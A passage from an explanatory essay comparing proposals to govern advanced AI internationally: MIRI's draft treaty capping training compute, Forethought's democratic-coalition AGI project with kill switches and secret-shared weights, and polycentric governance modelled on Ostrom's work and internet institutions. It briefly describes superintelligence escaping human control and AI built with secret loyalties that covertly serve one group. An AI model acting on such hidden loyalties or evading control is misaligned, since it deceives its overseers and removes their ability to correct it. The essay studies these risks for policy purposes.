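The evidence on individual rights is more direct. Keohane and colleagues report that the European Court of Human Rights had issued more than 8,000 judgments since 1960 and that complainants won 80 percent of the time. Its rulings dealt with abuses including torture in Northern Ireland, discrimination against gay people in the British military and the jailing of journalists in Turkey. An international court can therefore protect people from their own government even when they cannot leave the country.

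International bodies can also take rights away. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council, at the request of the United States, required states to freeze the assets of people on a list of suspected terrorists and their supporters. A committee drew up the list in closed meetings, without the hearing that accused people normally get. In Europe alone, about 450 people and institutions lost access to their assets. An AI authority that could cut people off from chips might treat them the same way.

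The deeper disagreement is about what makes a country democratic. Gartzke and Naoi think representation is the defining feature and that outside supervision weakens it. Keohane and colleagues reply that limits on direct popular participation can make a government more representative if those limits stop a small group from dominating it. They also deny claiming that international institutions always help democracy. They expect benefits mainly from institutions in which well-functioning democracies predominate, and harm from groupings of undemocratic states such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. This is a serious problem for a worldwide AI authority, which could do little without China.

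### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a full treaty with a commentary. It would stop the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think this could take decades. In their view, superintelligence built with present methods could escape human control and plausibly cause human extinction. They think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt.

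Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that any state could join but that the United States and China would lead. These two would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The Council would set policy and appoint the head of a technical body that would do the daily work. It could act only if all its members agreed, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change some limits immediately, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them. Other states could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them. Scher and colleagues chose this structure because no agreement could work without the two leading AI powers, and because a small Council could adapt the rules quickly.

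The agreement limits AI training by the amount of computation used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

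Companies could keep running the models they already had, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Verification relies on large training runs needing thousands of specialised chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. Smaller clusters could stay where they were. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. At the declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the work to check that operators had described it truthfully. Other inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to their destination. The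 United States and China would each gather their own intelligence too, because neither would trust the other to declare all its chips.

Limits on computation would not work for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run would need only 1/81 of the computation after four years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. The agreement therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers who had worked on these subjects and might keep track of where they went. Anyone persuaded by Hume would probably object most to the restrictions on research, because no university in any member state could study a question that the technical body had banned.

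A state that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members could also take these "Protective Actions" against states that had never joined or had withdrawn. The other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that followed the rules.

Scher and colleagues recognise that states could misuse such a power, and their text forbids members from using it as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime or extracting resources. A state that attacks must publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. Any member can accuse another of misuse, and the accused state has five days to explain itself. The Executive Council then reviews the action and, if it finds it unnecessary or disproportionate, can call for sanctions or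 require the attacker to give up AI hardware.

The draft's weakness is that its vetoes protect the United States and China from each other much better than they protect everyone else from those two. The Council decides by consensus, so if either country launched an unjustified attack, it could apparently block a finding against itself. Surprise inspections of suspected secret sites also need the Council's consent, so either country could refuse one on its own territory. The draft has no independent court to which another state could appeal.

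The draft also became outdated quickly. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was safe to let companies keep running existing models, because those models could do little to help build superintelligence. They warned that if AI came to automate much of AI development, governments would need more intrusive controls on how people used it. By 2026, according to Amodei, AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. An agreement signed now might therefore need to grant more power than this draft does, and abuse of that power would be more dangerous.

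### The advocates of 2026

Calls for international control multiplied around the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, when Finland and Norway published their joint appeal. Many of these calls were for much less than Scher and colleagues propose.

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to lead the organisation that enforces the worldwide ban on chemical weapons. That ban is a useful precedent for inspections, and Scher and colleagues modelled their own surprise inspections on it. The nuclear precedent is less encouraging. Scher and colleagues credit the non-proliferation treaty with limiting the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it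 and built weapons, and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues think that with superintelligence, a single failure of that kind could be fatal.

Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, goes further in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), arguing that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Scher and colleagues support the same urgency on technical grounds, arguing that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous capability, and that a limit on training can't contain a dangerous model once it exists.

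Amodei wants international coordination without a common authority. National regulators would test frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and could block the release of unsafe ones. Amodei thinks these rules would work better, and burden companies less, if countries made their standards compatible and their regulators learned from each other. A coalition led by democracies would coordinate these efforts, and each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs". Members would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, so the coalition would also be a way to compete with China.

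Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, described the week's events at the UN in a *Statement* (2026). Executives including Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre welcomed the appeals but found them too vague. He wants every country to license AI companies immediately, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also wants a halt to self-improving AI. Countries could do most of this separately, but a halt in one country would not bind developers elsewhere.

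### Would the authority be worth capturing?

Any great power would gain by controlling a body strong enough to restrain the others. Gartzke and Naoi explain why this danger grows with the body's usefulness. An international institution makes a difference only when it requires something that a national government would not have done anyway, and the more it requires, the more governments and companies gain by blocking it or taking it over. Keohane and colleagues call pressure from special interests their critics' most important point. They leave to further research the question of when international bodies are more exposed to it than democratic governments acting alone.

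Supporters can answer that superintelligence is the greatest prize, whether or not an authority exists. The first company or state to build it would hold the system itself. Whoever captured the technical body in the draft agreement would not gain superintelligence, because the body doesn't build it. To use the body to get ahead, they would need an exemption for their own training, which either the United States or China could veto.

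International bodies are also weak without states' help. Keohane and colleagues point out that they depend on governments for money, administration and force, and that governments can refuse to comply. If someone took over the technical body and issued outrageous orders, Washington and Beijing could ignore them, though they could ignore reasonable orders just as easily.

A more difficult problem is that the two powers could capture the authority together, exempting their own projects and keeping chips from everyone else. A country like Kazakhstan, which now deals with both, would then face a cartel, much as taxpayers would if two competing governments agreed on a common tax rate. Giving states without frontier AI some seats on the Council would make this deal harder to reach. But every new member would also have a veto, which would make it harder to tighten the limits as algorithms improved.

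## The case for an AI project run by a coalition of democracies

An authority led jointly by the United States and China would have to give each a veto. The research group Forethought has sketched a way around this, in which the United States and eight allies would build AGI together and ban rival projects in their own countries. Forethought published the plan in January 2026 with several supporting papers. Their introduction, *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), describes most of the work as unfinished and part of a line of research that the group does not plan to continue. The plan is still concrete enough to test because it comes with a draft treaty that sets out who would vote on what.

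### How an AGI project could become a world government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar argue that the first organisation to build AGI might end up governing the world without anyone planning it.

The argument assumes that developers can solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals they give it. Someone then has to choose the goals. MacAskill and Hadshar think the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say whenever the AI's written principles are unclear or need changing. The board would then control the AI and, by default, the systems the project built later.

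The argument also depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. If the explosion is large enough, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and the project gains a decisive strategic advantage unless someone quickly stops it. It might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, build an army very fast, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. Nobody could force the project to give power back, though it could choose to, for example by publishing its models.

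The intelligence explosion is the most doubtful step in the argument. MacAskill and Hadshar call their examples speculative, and say only that the evidence does not rule out an explosion that is very fast, long and concentrated in one project. If progress were slower, or depended on outside suppliers, other countries would have time to bargain. MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since first drafting the plan, partly because he now thinks a muted explosion is more likely.

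MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely developer to become a world government, because its own government has far more force and can take it over. A national project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared its models. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that these threats would work less well against a coalition, which would have more force and fewer adversaries and could include the whole chip supply chain. A coalition therefore weakens the outside resistance that Kant relied on, and its members would have to restrain one another instead.

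### Why several governments, and why democracies

MacAskill and Hadshar ask what would be desirable if the first AGI project might become a world government. Their answers are tentative, and they don't claim that a coalition project is the best option overall.

MacAskill and Hadshar would rather have governments in charge than a company, because corporate governance isn't designed to control political power. A company's AGI might obey its chief executive, who could outwit or ignore the board. Even if the board kept control, power would lie with the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society. MacAskill and Hadshar also expect that a government would eventually take over a private project, in haste and without allies.

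They prefer several governments to one because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. In what they call a very simplified model, there is a 20 percent chance at any time that a democracy's leader has authoritarian impulses. If one leader controls the project, the chance of an attempt to make it autocratic is also 20 percent. If *n* leaders must cooperate in the attempt, the chance is 0.2ⁿ, which is 0.16 percent for four leaders.

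Their main reason for leaving some countries out is that the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power to a project that included every country, and might then build AGI alone. They also cite a survey in 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join a coalition project.

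They also argue that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding autocracy. Moving from one ruler to a government that represents 100 million people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. But this way of counting makes leaving out more than 7 billion people seem minor, even though those people would have to live under the world government too.

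Within the coalition, MacAskill and Hadshar want each country to have a fixed share of the votes. If votes were proportional to population, a country could gain power after AGI by rapidly creating digital citizens. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. They admit that fixed shares could become very disproportionate as populations change, which is one reason they want the arrangement to be temporary.

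### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill turned these preferences into a design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He based the design on Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s.

The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other governments could join later by investing, and the draft treaty invites China to do so. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its importance in chipmaking, because MacAskill thinks leaving it out would make China more likely to join. MacAskill calls the founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but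 doubts the United States would accept a less dominant role.

The project would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI and, eventually, superintelligence. Members would need its approval for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit 1,000 times higher than the one in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. The project's own training runs might be three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts in return for a lead long enough to slow down or pause when development becomes dangerous.

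Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they stayed below the limit and did not attack members. Countries in good standing would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose AI-related trade with the members.

Votes would follow ownership, but only countries could vote. The United States would have 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. The project would reserve 10 percent for countries in good standing and gradually sell the remaining 23 percent to other governments, companies and individuals.

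A simple majority would be enough for most decisions. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its principles, when to release a model, which countries are in good standing and how to amend the treaty.

MacAskill proposes physical safeguards as well as votes, because the United States might seize the project once the project had built AGI. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. MacAskill thinks the United States might well refuse this, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

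The project would also encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. It could do this with Shamir's secret sharing. In a simple version for three people, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person gets one other point on the line. Any two people can draw the line and find the secret, but one person cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. For nine founders, the project could use a curve that takes six points to determine, so that any six of them could find the secret together.

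MacAskill proposes splitting the weights among the founders only "if technically feasible", and the split would protect a stored model much better than a running one. A computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so whoever controls the data centre could copy them at that moment unless the hardware prevented it.

The arrangement would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

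### What the United States could decide alone

MacAskill argues that the United States might agree to the plan because it "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly that the country would largely control. The United States would share the costs with allies, attract their researchers and have first claim on the best chips. Allies could also press it to agree by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets or build a rival system. MacAskill adds that these threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States. But requiring less of the United States also means placing fewer limits on the country most able to abuse the project.

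With 52 percent of the votes, the United States would win every ordinary vote even if every other member opposed it. Forethought's introduction to the series presents this as an advantage, since "letting the US call the shots day to day" makes the project more feasible and less bureaucratic. The draft's list of major decisions does not include starting a training run or using a new model inside the project before its release. Members would have to agree on a safety policy by a two-thirds vote, and that policy might cover both decisions. If it did not, the United States could apparently make them alone.

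The United States' power over major decisions depends largely on whether companies' shares count towards the voting total, which the draft treaty does not specify. Votes are proportional to equity, but companies have no votes. If their shares count towards the total, the United States has 52 percent of the vote. If they don't, and companies buy all the shares for sale, it has 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent of the vote, just over two-thirds.

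The 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing may not carry votes either, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

| Shares that count towards the total | United States | Other eight founders together |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 15% |
| All except the 10 points for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 16.7% |
| All except the 23 points for sale | 67.5% | 19.5% |
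| Founders' shares only | 77.6% | 22.4% |

Companies and individuals would have to hold 22 of the 23 points for the United States to reach two-thirds in this way, or 12 if the shares reserved for countries in good standing did not count. The United States might start above two-thirds, because the project would sell the 23 points in stages and the draft has no rule on whether unsold shares count.

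The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes and leaves out MacAskill's requirement that six founders agree, which would solve this problem. If the United States held 67.5 percent of the votes under this draft, it could choose the AI's principles, declare any country not in good standing and amend the treaty, including the clause that makes the arrangement temporary. The other founders would then have no legal way to contest its control. Drafters could easily prevent this by including the six-founder rule and defining the total, but allies would need to insist on both before signing.

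### How much protection extra leaders give

The voting rules also determine *n* in MacAskill and Hadshar's model. If an American leader could turn the project to autocratic ends through ordinary decisions, no other leader would have to cooperate. Then *n* is 1 and the chance stays at 20 percent, however many countries have joined.

If the attempt needed a major decision and the treaty included the six-founder rule, the American leader would need the support of at least five of the other eight leaders. The chance that the American leader has authoritarian impulses is 20 percent, and the chance that at least five of the others do is about 1 percent if leaders' impulses are independent of one another. The chance of both is then about 0.2 percent, close to the original figure for four leaders.

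However, the risks that leaders of allied democracies turn authoritarian are not independent. A war scare, a political movement, or bad advice from an AI that every member government used could affect all the leaders at once. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a common shock that turns every leader authoritarian, and their risks are independent without it. If each leader's total risk is still 20 percent, the risk without the shock is 15.8 percent, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158 = 0.20. The chance that four leaders all turn authoritarian is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158⁴, or about 5.1 percent.

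| Leaders who must all cooperate | Independent leaders | With a 5% common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.1% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 5.0% |

Requiring four leaders to agree still cuts the risk by about three-quarters, but the remaining risk is more than 30 times what it would be if the leaders decided independently. Adding more members reduces the risk almost no further, since it can't fall below the chance of the shock. Nobody has measured either the 20 percent or the 5 percent. The calculation also covers only plots in which leaders must act together, whereas one bad leader may be enough when several states have AGI projects of their own.

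Another reason MacAskill expects a coalition to be safer is that each country would fear that the others might disempower it, and so would demand checks and balances before joining. Intelsat provides some evidence for this.

### How the United States lost control of Intelsat

In the early 1960s the US government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to avoid a satellite monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T, because it expected AT&T to serve mainly rich countries. So in 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build a global satellite system with other countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States chose this approach with little pressure from other countries.

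Pelton (2025), who worked at Comsat in the 1960s, reports in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* that Washington first thought of a series of bilateral deals, but European governments negotiated as a bloc and insisted on the international organisation that became Intelsat. That history supports MacAskill's advice that allies form a coalition before they approach Washington about AGI.

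The founders agreed on temporary terms in August 1964. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave the United States 61 percent of the votes and the United Kingdom, the next largest holder, 8.4 percent. New members could take no more than 17 percent between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room. The American share therefore couldn't fall below 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6 percent.

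Under Intelsat's 1964 agreement, the United States could win an ordinary vote alone, but 14 kinds of decision also needed 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If a dispute over certain items, such as a launch or a contract, lasted more than 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, which those three countries could supply without Europe. The 14 kinds of decision included budgets and large contracts. MacAskill's list of decisions that need allies' support leaves out budgets, so his plan would give allies less say over spending than they had in 1964.

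Members took most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. But Comsat managed the system, and Abbott Washburn called the organisation in those years "very much a creature of the United States" in an interview archived by COMSAT History.

The 1964 agreement also required members to negotiate permanent terms, which took effect in 1973 and removed Comsat as manager after a transition. Under the new voting rules, reproduced in *Article IX* on the website of Japan's space agency, JAXA, no board member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, regardless of its investment. Important decisions needed the support of either at least four board members who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three board members. The other members could therefore use the second route to pass a decision that the United States had blocked under the first.

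The American stake in Intelsat, held by Comsat, had fallen further by 1996, to 19 percent according to GAO, the US government's auditor, though it was still the largest single share. By then, regional satellite systems and undersea fibre-optic cables had taken much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Intelsat shows that a leading power can accept temporary control and later give it up, but the conditions that made this possible may not hold for AGI. Everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and the United States accepted less influence later in order to get its way quickly. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would have less reason to make this trade if its dominance in AI were likely to grow. Five years after AGI, the country could be far stronger than when the project began.

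The allies' bargaining position might also weaken. They now have more leverage than Europe had in 1964, because the United States can't make the best chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Forethought notes that this dependence could end once the United States had enough chips to build AGI. By the time members negotiated permanent terms, the allies might have little left to withhold except their parts of the model and access to the kill switches.

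Intelsat's voting shares also reflected how much each member used the satellites, so the American share could fall as traffic elsewhere grew, whereas the shares in MacAskill's plan are fixed. Members of Intelsat could leave at three months' notice, but the draft AGI treaty has no clause on leaving. Intelsat eventually faced competitors, while the AGI project would forbid its members to create competitors to it.

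Even Intelsat's deadline for permanent terms was not strict. Members had hoped to replace the 1964 agreement by January 1970 but did so three years late, and the old terms stayed in force in the meantime. The draft AGI treaty has no rule for what would happen if members failed to agree in time. If the old terms continued, the United States could keep its majority by refusing every alternative.

### One project or several

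In Forethought's earlier paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson, another researcher there, call it very unclear whether merging Western AGI development into a single project would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. This is consistent with Hadshar's paper with MacAskill, since a person can think a single project unwise and still want several governments to control it if it happens.

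Hadshar and Davidson begin by arguing that rival AI developers have the expertise to notice one another's misconduct and a reason to expose it. Rivals also have to sell their best systems to keep up, which gives the rest of the world access to powerful AI. A single project could keep its best models to itself. It could also more easily build AI with secret loyalties, meaning AI that covertly serves one person or group, because fewer outsiders could detect them.

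They also expect a single project to work more closely with the US government. There is only one president, and a single project would not have to share the government's attention with other companies. A coalition would reduce the danger of this closeness if allies had real influence. It would do less to replace the outside experts and the commercial pressure to sell, since MacAskill's plan bans competing frontier projects in member countries.

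The usual argument for merging projects is that it would reduce racing, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Hadshar and Davidson agree that it would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but think regulation could also do this. Competition can also improve safety, when developers examine one another's systems or customers can tell which ones are safer. A merged Western project might prompt China to merge its own efforts and speed up. The Western project might also be harder to steal from, but more tempting to attack. Overall, merging could either ease or intensify the race with China.

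A single project could have safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these would last, because the project could choose to abandon them, whereas a company facing competitors has to keep selling to survive. They ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. MacAskill's kill switches and divided weights are meant to be a stronger safeguard than a promise, but they would have to work against the country that hosts half of the data centres.

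Hadshar and Davidson list several ways they could be wrong. Governments might fail to regulate a race between Western companies, or might be able to secure one project but not several. China might lack the chips to respond. The danger from misaligned AI or the spread of weapons might outweigh the danger from concentrated power. They doubt this last point, but they put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent. Readers who think it is much higher have more reason to favour a single project.

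Hadshar and Davidson disagree with people who think a single project is inevitable because training runs will become too expensive for more than one, or because the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Two projects can both make a profit if total revenue is more than twice the cost of building AGI. A government could also limit the leader's advantage by requiring it to sell access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computation.

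They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single project could be limited to training and safety-testing models, which private companies would then adapt and sell. Or several developers could continue to compete, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

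## The case for many linked authorities with no single head

Hadshar and Davidson's last option has many developers but only one body that approves their most powerful models. Other writers would divide the job of approval too. They think there are alternatives to both one global regulator and unrestrained rivalry, because several bodies already share the work of governing many things that cross borders. A flight from Nairobi to Paris has to satisfy both Kenyan and European aviation authorities, which follow standards that states agreed through a UN agency. The airline's insurers have their own requirements, and none of these bodies runs the others.

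Under polycentric governance, many centres of authority act independently but adjust to one another. Its supporters hope to have common standards while keeping the alternatives that competition among states offers.

### What the Ostroms found

Charles Tiebout, who had imagined families choosing between towns, helped introduce the idea. In 1961 he and the political scientists Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren wrote about American metropolitan areas, where many cities and public agencies ran services side by side. Reformers thought this was chaotic and wanted to merge them. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren called such areas polycentric because they had many formally independent centres of decision. Researchers had to find out case by case whether the centres worked as a system. The centres might do so by taking account of one another as they competed, making contracts, or using a central mechanism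 to settle disputes.

Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, tested the reformers' view that large central police departments work better than small ones. In the 1970s she and her colleagues studied departments in Indianapolis, Chicago, St Louis and other cities. They found no case in which a large central department did better, across several measures, than smaller departments serving similar neighbourhoods. Centralising did help with some tasks. Areas with many independent patrol forces were more efficient, as were areas where only a few producers ran radio communications and crime laboratories. An AI network could divide its work similarly, with many institutes testing models and a few running the secure computers they need.

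Ostrom also studied resources that people share and can use up, such as fisheries and irrigation water. In one comparison, 18 of 25 irrigation systems run by farmers performed well, a higher share than among systems run by governments. She looked for the specific rules behind such successes but gave up, because they varied too much from place to place. The successful systems did have some broader conditions in common:

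- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules fit local conditions, and most of the people affected can help to change them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow if someone keeps breaking the rules.
- People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
- If the resource is part of a larger system, there are further layers of organisation above the local one.

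Ostrom's laboratory experiments tested whether people can cooperate when nobody can force them to. Eight people each decided how many tokens to invest in a shared resource, which paid less if they invested too much. The group would have earned most by investing 36 tokens in total. Game theory predicted 64, and people who could not communicate invested even more. When people could talk face to face between rounds, they earned much more, although nobody could enforce a promise. People who could fine one another but not talk spent so much on fines that they lost much of the benefit. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90 percent of the possible maximum.

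Ostrom's *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* (2009) applied these lessons to a global problem. She argued that policies adopted only at a global level would not create enough trust among citizens and firms. Smaller units could try different methods and compare the results if information networks and monitoring linked them.

AI differs from these cases in two ways. Farmers who take too much water from a shared canal soon run short themselves, whereas an AI company can profit from a release that mostly harms strangers abroad. The police departments and most of the farmers were also under governments with courts that could settle a serious dispute. The Ostroms' evidence therefore strongly suggests that many authorities within a country can do better than one, but it is much weaker on whether such authorities could manage with no government above them.

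### Deudney on restraint without a ruler

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that anarchy and hierarchy both threaten freedom. Anyone may attack when there is no common authority, while a single ruler can keep order but also become a tyrant whom nobody can stop. Deudney's alternative is "negarchy", in which independent units bind one another without a ruler. Inoguchi (2008), reviewing the book, describes negarchy as order that comes mainly from mutual restraint.

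Deudney's main example in *The Philadelphian system* (1995, online 2009) is the American union between 1787 and 1861. Under its constitution, states could not make treaties, and they needed the consent of Congress to keep troops in peacetime. The federal government had only a small army, and the states kept their militias. This made it hard for one state to conquer another, or for the federal government to conquer them all.

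The union protected the states from one another much better than it protected the people inside them. By 1860 the southern states held nearly four million people in slavery. The arrangement broke down when eleven states tried to leave and the others stopped them by force.

Deudney objects to a world ruler, much as Kant did, but he is not simply an opponent of global governance. According to Princeton University Press' page on *Bounding Power*, the book concludes that "mutually restraining world government is now necessary for security", because technology has enlarged the area within which people need protection from one another. Inoguchi complains that the book does not explain how the world could reach such a government without a good deal of violence or a rigid hierarchy, both of which Deudney wants to avoid.

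Some AI proposals already include elements of negarchy. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve medium-sized training runs. MacAskill proposes splitting a model's weights so that no founding country could use them alone. These arrangements work without a ruler, but they protect only the countries whose consent they require.

### Komaitis and the internet's institutions

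In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, the internet policy writer Komaitis (2026) responds to the call that Finland and Norway led in September. He considers the call's demand for mandatory testing and independent evaluators essential, but has doubts about its proposal to explore a new international institution. He thinks the more urgent problem is that too few bodies can test a frontier model. Governments may end up relying on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies.

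Komaitis points out that no single organisation runs the internet. Several bodies each have a narrow job, and they differ in how much pressure they can apply.

| Body | Job | Means of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Writes technical standards that let different networks work together | None, since adoption is voluntary |
| Regional Internet Registries | Coordinate internet addresses within each region | Can withdraw a member's addresses for breach of contract |
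| Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) | Coordinates domain names and other identifiers worldwide | Contracts with companies that run or sell many domain names |
| Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) | Respond to attacks on a particular network, sector or country | Usually only advice |
| Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) | Helps response teams share information across borders | Can exclude a member |

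His best example is computer security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, disrupted much of the internet, and the response was uncoordinated. A coordination centre opened soon afterwards, but it did not become a world authority on cybersecurity. Response teams formed in many countries and industries, and in 1990 they set up FIRST, a forum for sharing what they learned.

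Komaitis wants AI safety institutes to develop in a similar way. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a danger in a local language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. Common standards would make a test in London comparable with one in Nairobi. Accreditation would show which institutes could be trusted with sensitive models, and companies would give those institutes controlled access.

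He concedes that AI has "a far more concentrated architecture" than the internet, with a few companies controlling most of the computing power, money and expertise. This weakens the comparison considerably. A network operator in the 1990s had to follow common standards to reach everyone else's users, so the IETF did not need to compel anyone. But an AI company can sell a model without cooperating with any foreign institute.

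Internet governance was also more centralized than the table suggests. The US government oversaw ICANN's central functions under a contract until 2016. Shared governance of addresses and standards did not stop a few companies from dominating what people do online. *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* (Komaitis, 2026) itself describes how the platforms' "walled gardens" eroded the freedom the early internet gave its users.

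Still, narrow powers are harder to abuse. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's internet domains, and ICANN refused, saying it had no authority to impose sanctions. Because ICANN lacks that authority even against an aggressor, no one can use it to punish a dissident country either.

### A regime complex for AI

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping international bodies that govern one subject with no single head. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives climate change and global health as examples. Different groups of countries can work on different problems, and they can start without waiting for a treaty. But the bodies may duplicate one another's work or leave gaps, and a government that dislikes one forum can turn to another. The paper cites cyberspace as a cautionary example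 of how badly discord between great powers can fragment such a system.

*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI already has a weak regime complex. Many bodies deal with AI, but they mostly work separately and their agreements are vague. Every member of the G20 supports fairness in AI, for example, even though the EU and China have very different ideas of what fairness allows in facial recognition. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted recommendations on AI ethics in 2021, but by early 2023 fewer than a quarter were working with the agency to carry them out.

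Roberts and colleagues would strengthen these bodies before creating new ones. They want the bodies to align their targets, share information and agree on how to resolve conflicts. An expert organisation such as the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, could supply common evidence until a more representative body was ready.

Supporters of linked authorities give three main reasons for rejecting an "IAEA for AI", a central body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its mandate might be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. It would need unprecedented powers to cover everything from biased hiring software to weapons. And it would be easier to capture than the nuclear agency, because large technology companies have so much to gain from influencing it.

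Roberts and colleagues also argue that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear materials. This is true of most AI software but much less true of frontier training, which needs specialised chips. Their case against a central body is therefore stronger for AI in general than for the few models that most worry supporters of such a body.

Roberts and colleagues use climate policy as their precedent. After the Copenhagen summit failed in 2009, governments put less effort into one central bargain and encouraged countries, cities and companies to make their own commitments. Roberts and colleagues cite research showing that the boldest pledges were also the most credible, but acknowledge that some governments and companies have broken their pledges. Global emissions were still rising when Roberts and colleagues wrote. Gradual progress also helps more against a harm that builds up over decades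 than against one that a single release could cause.

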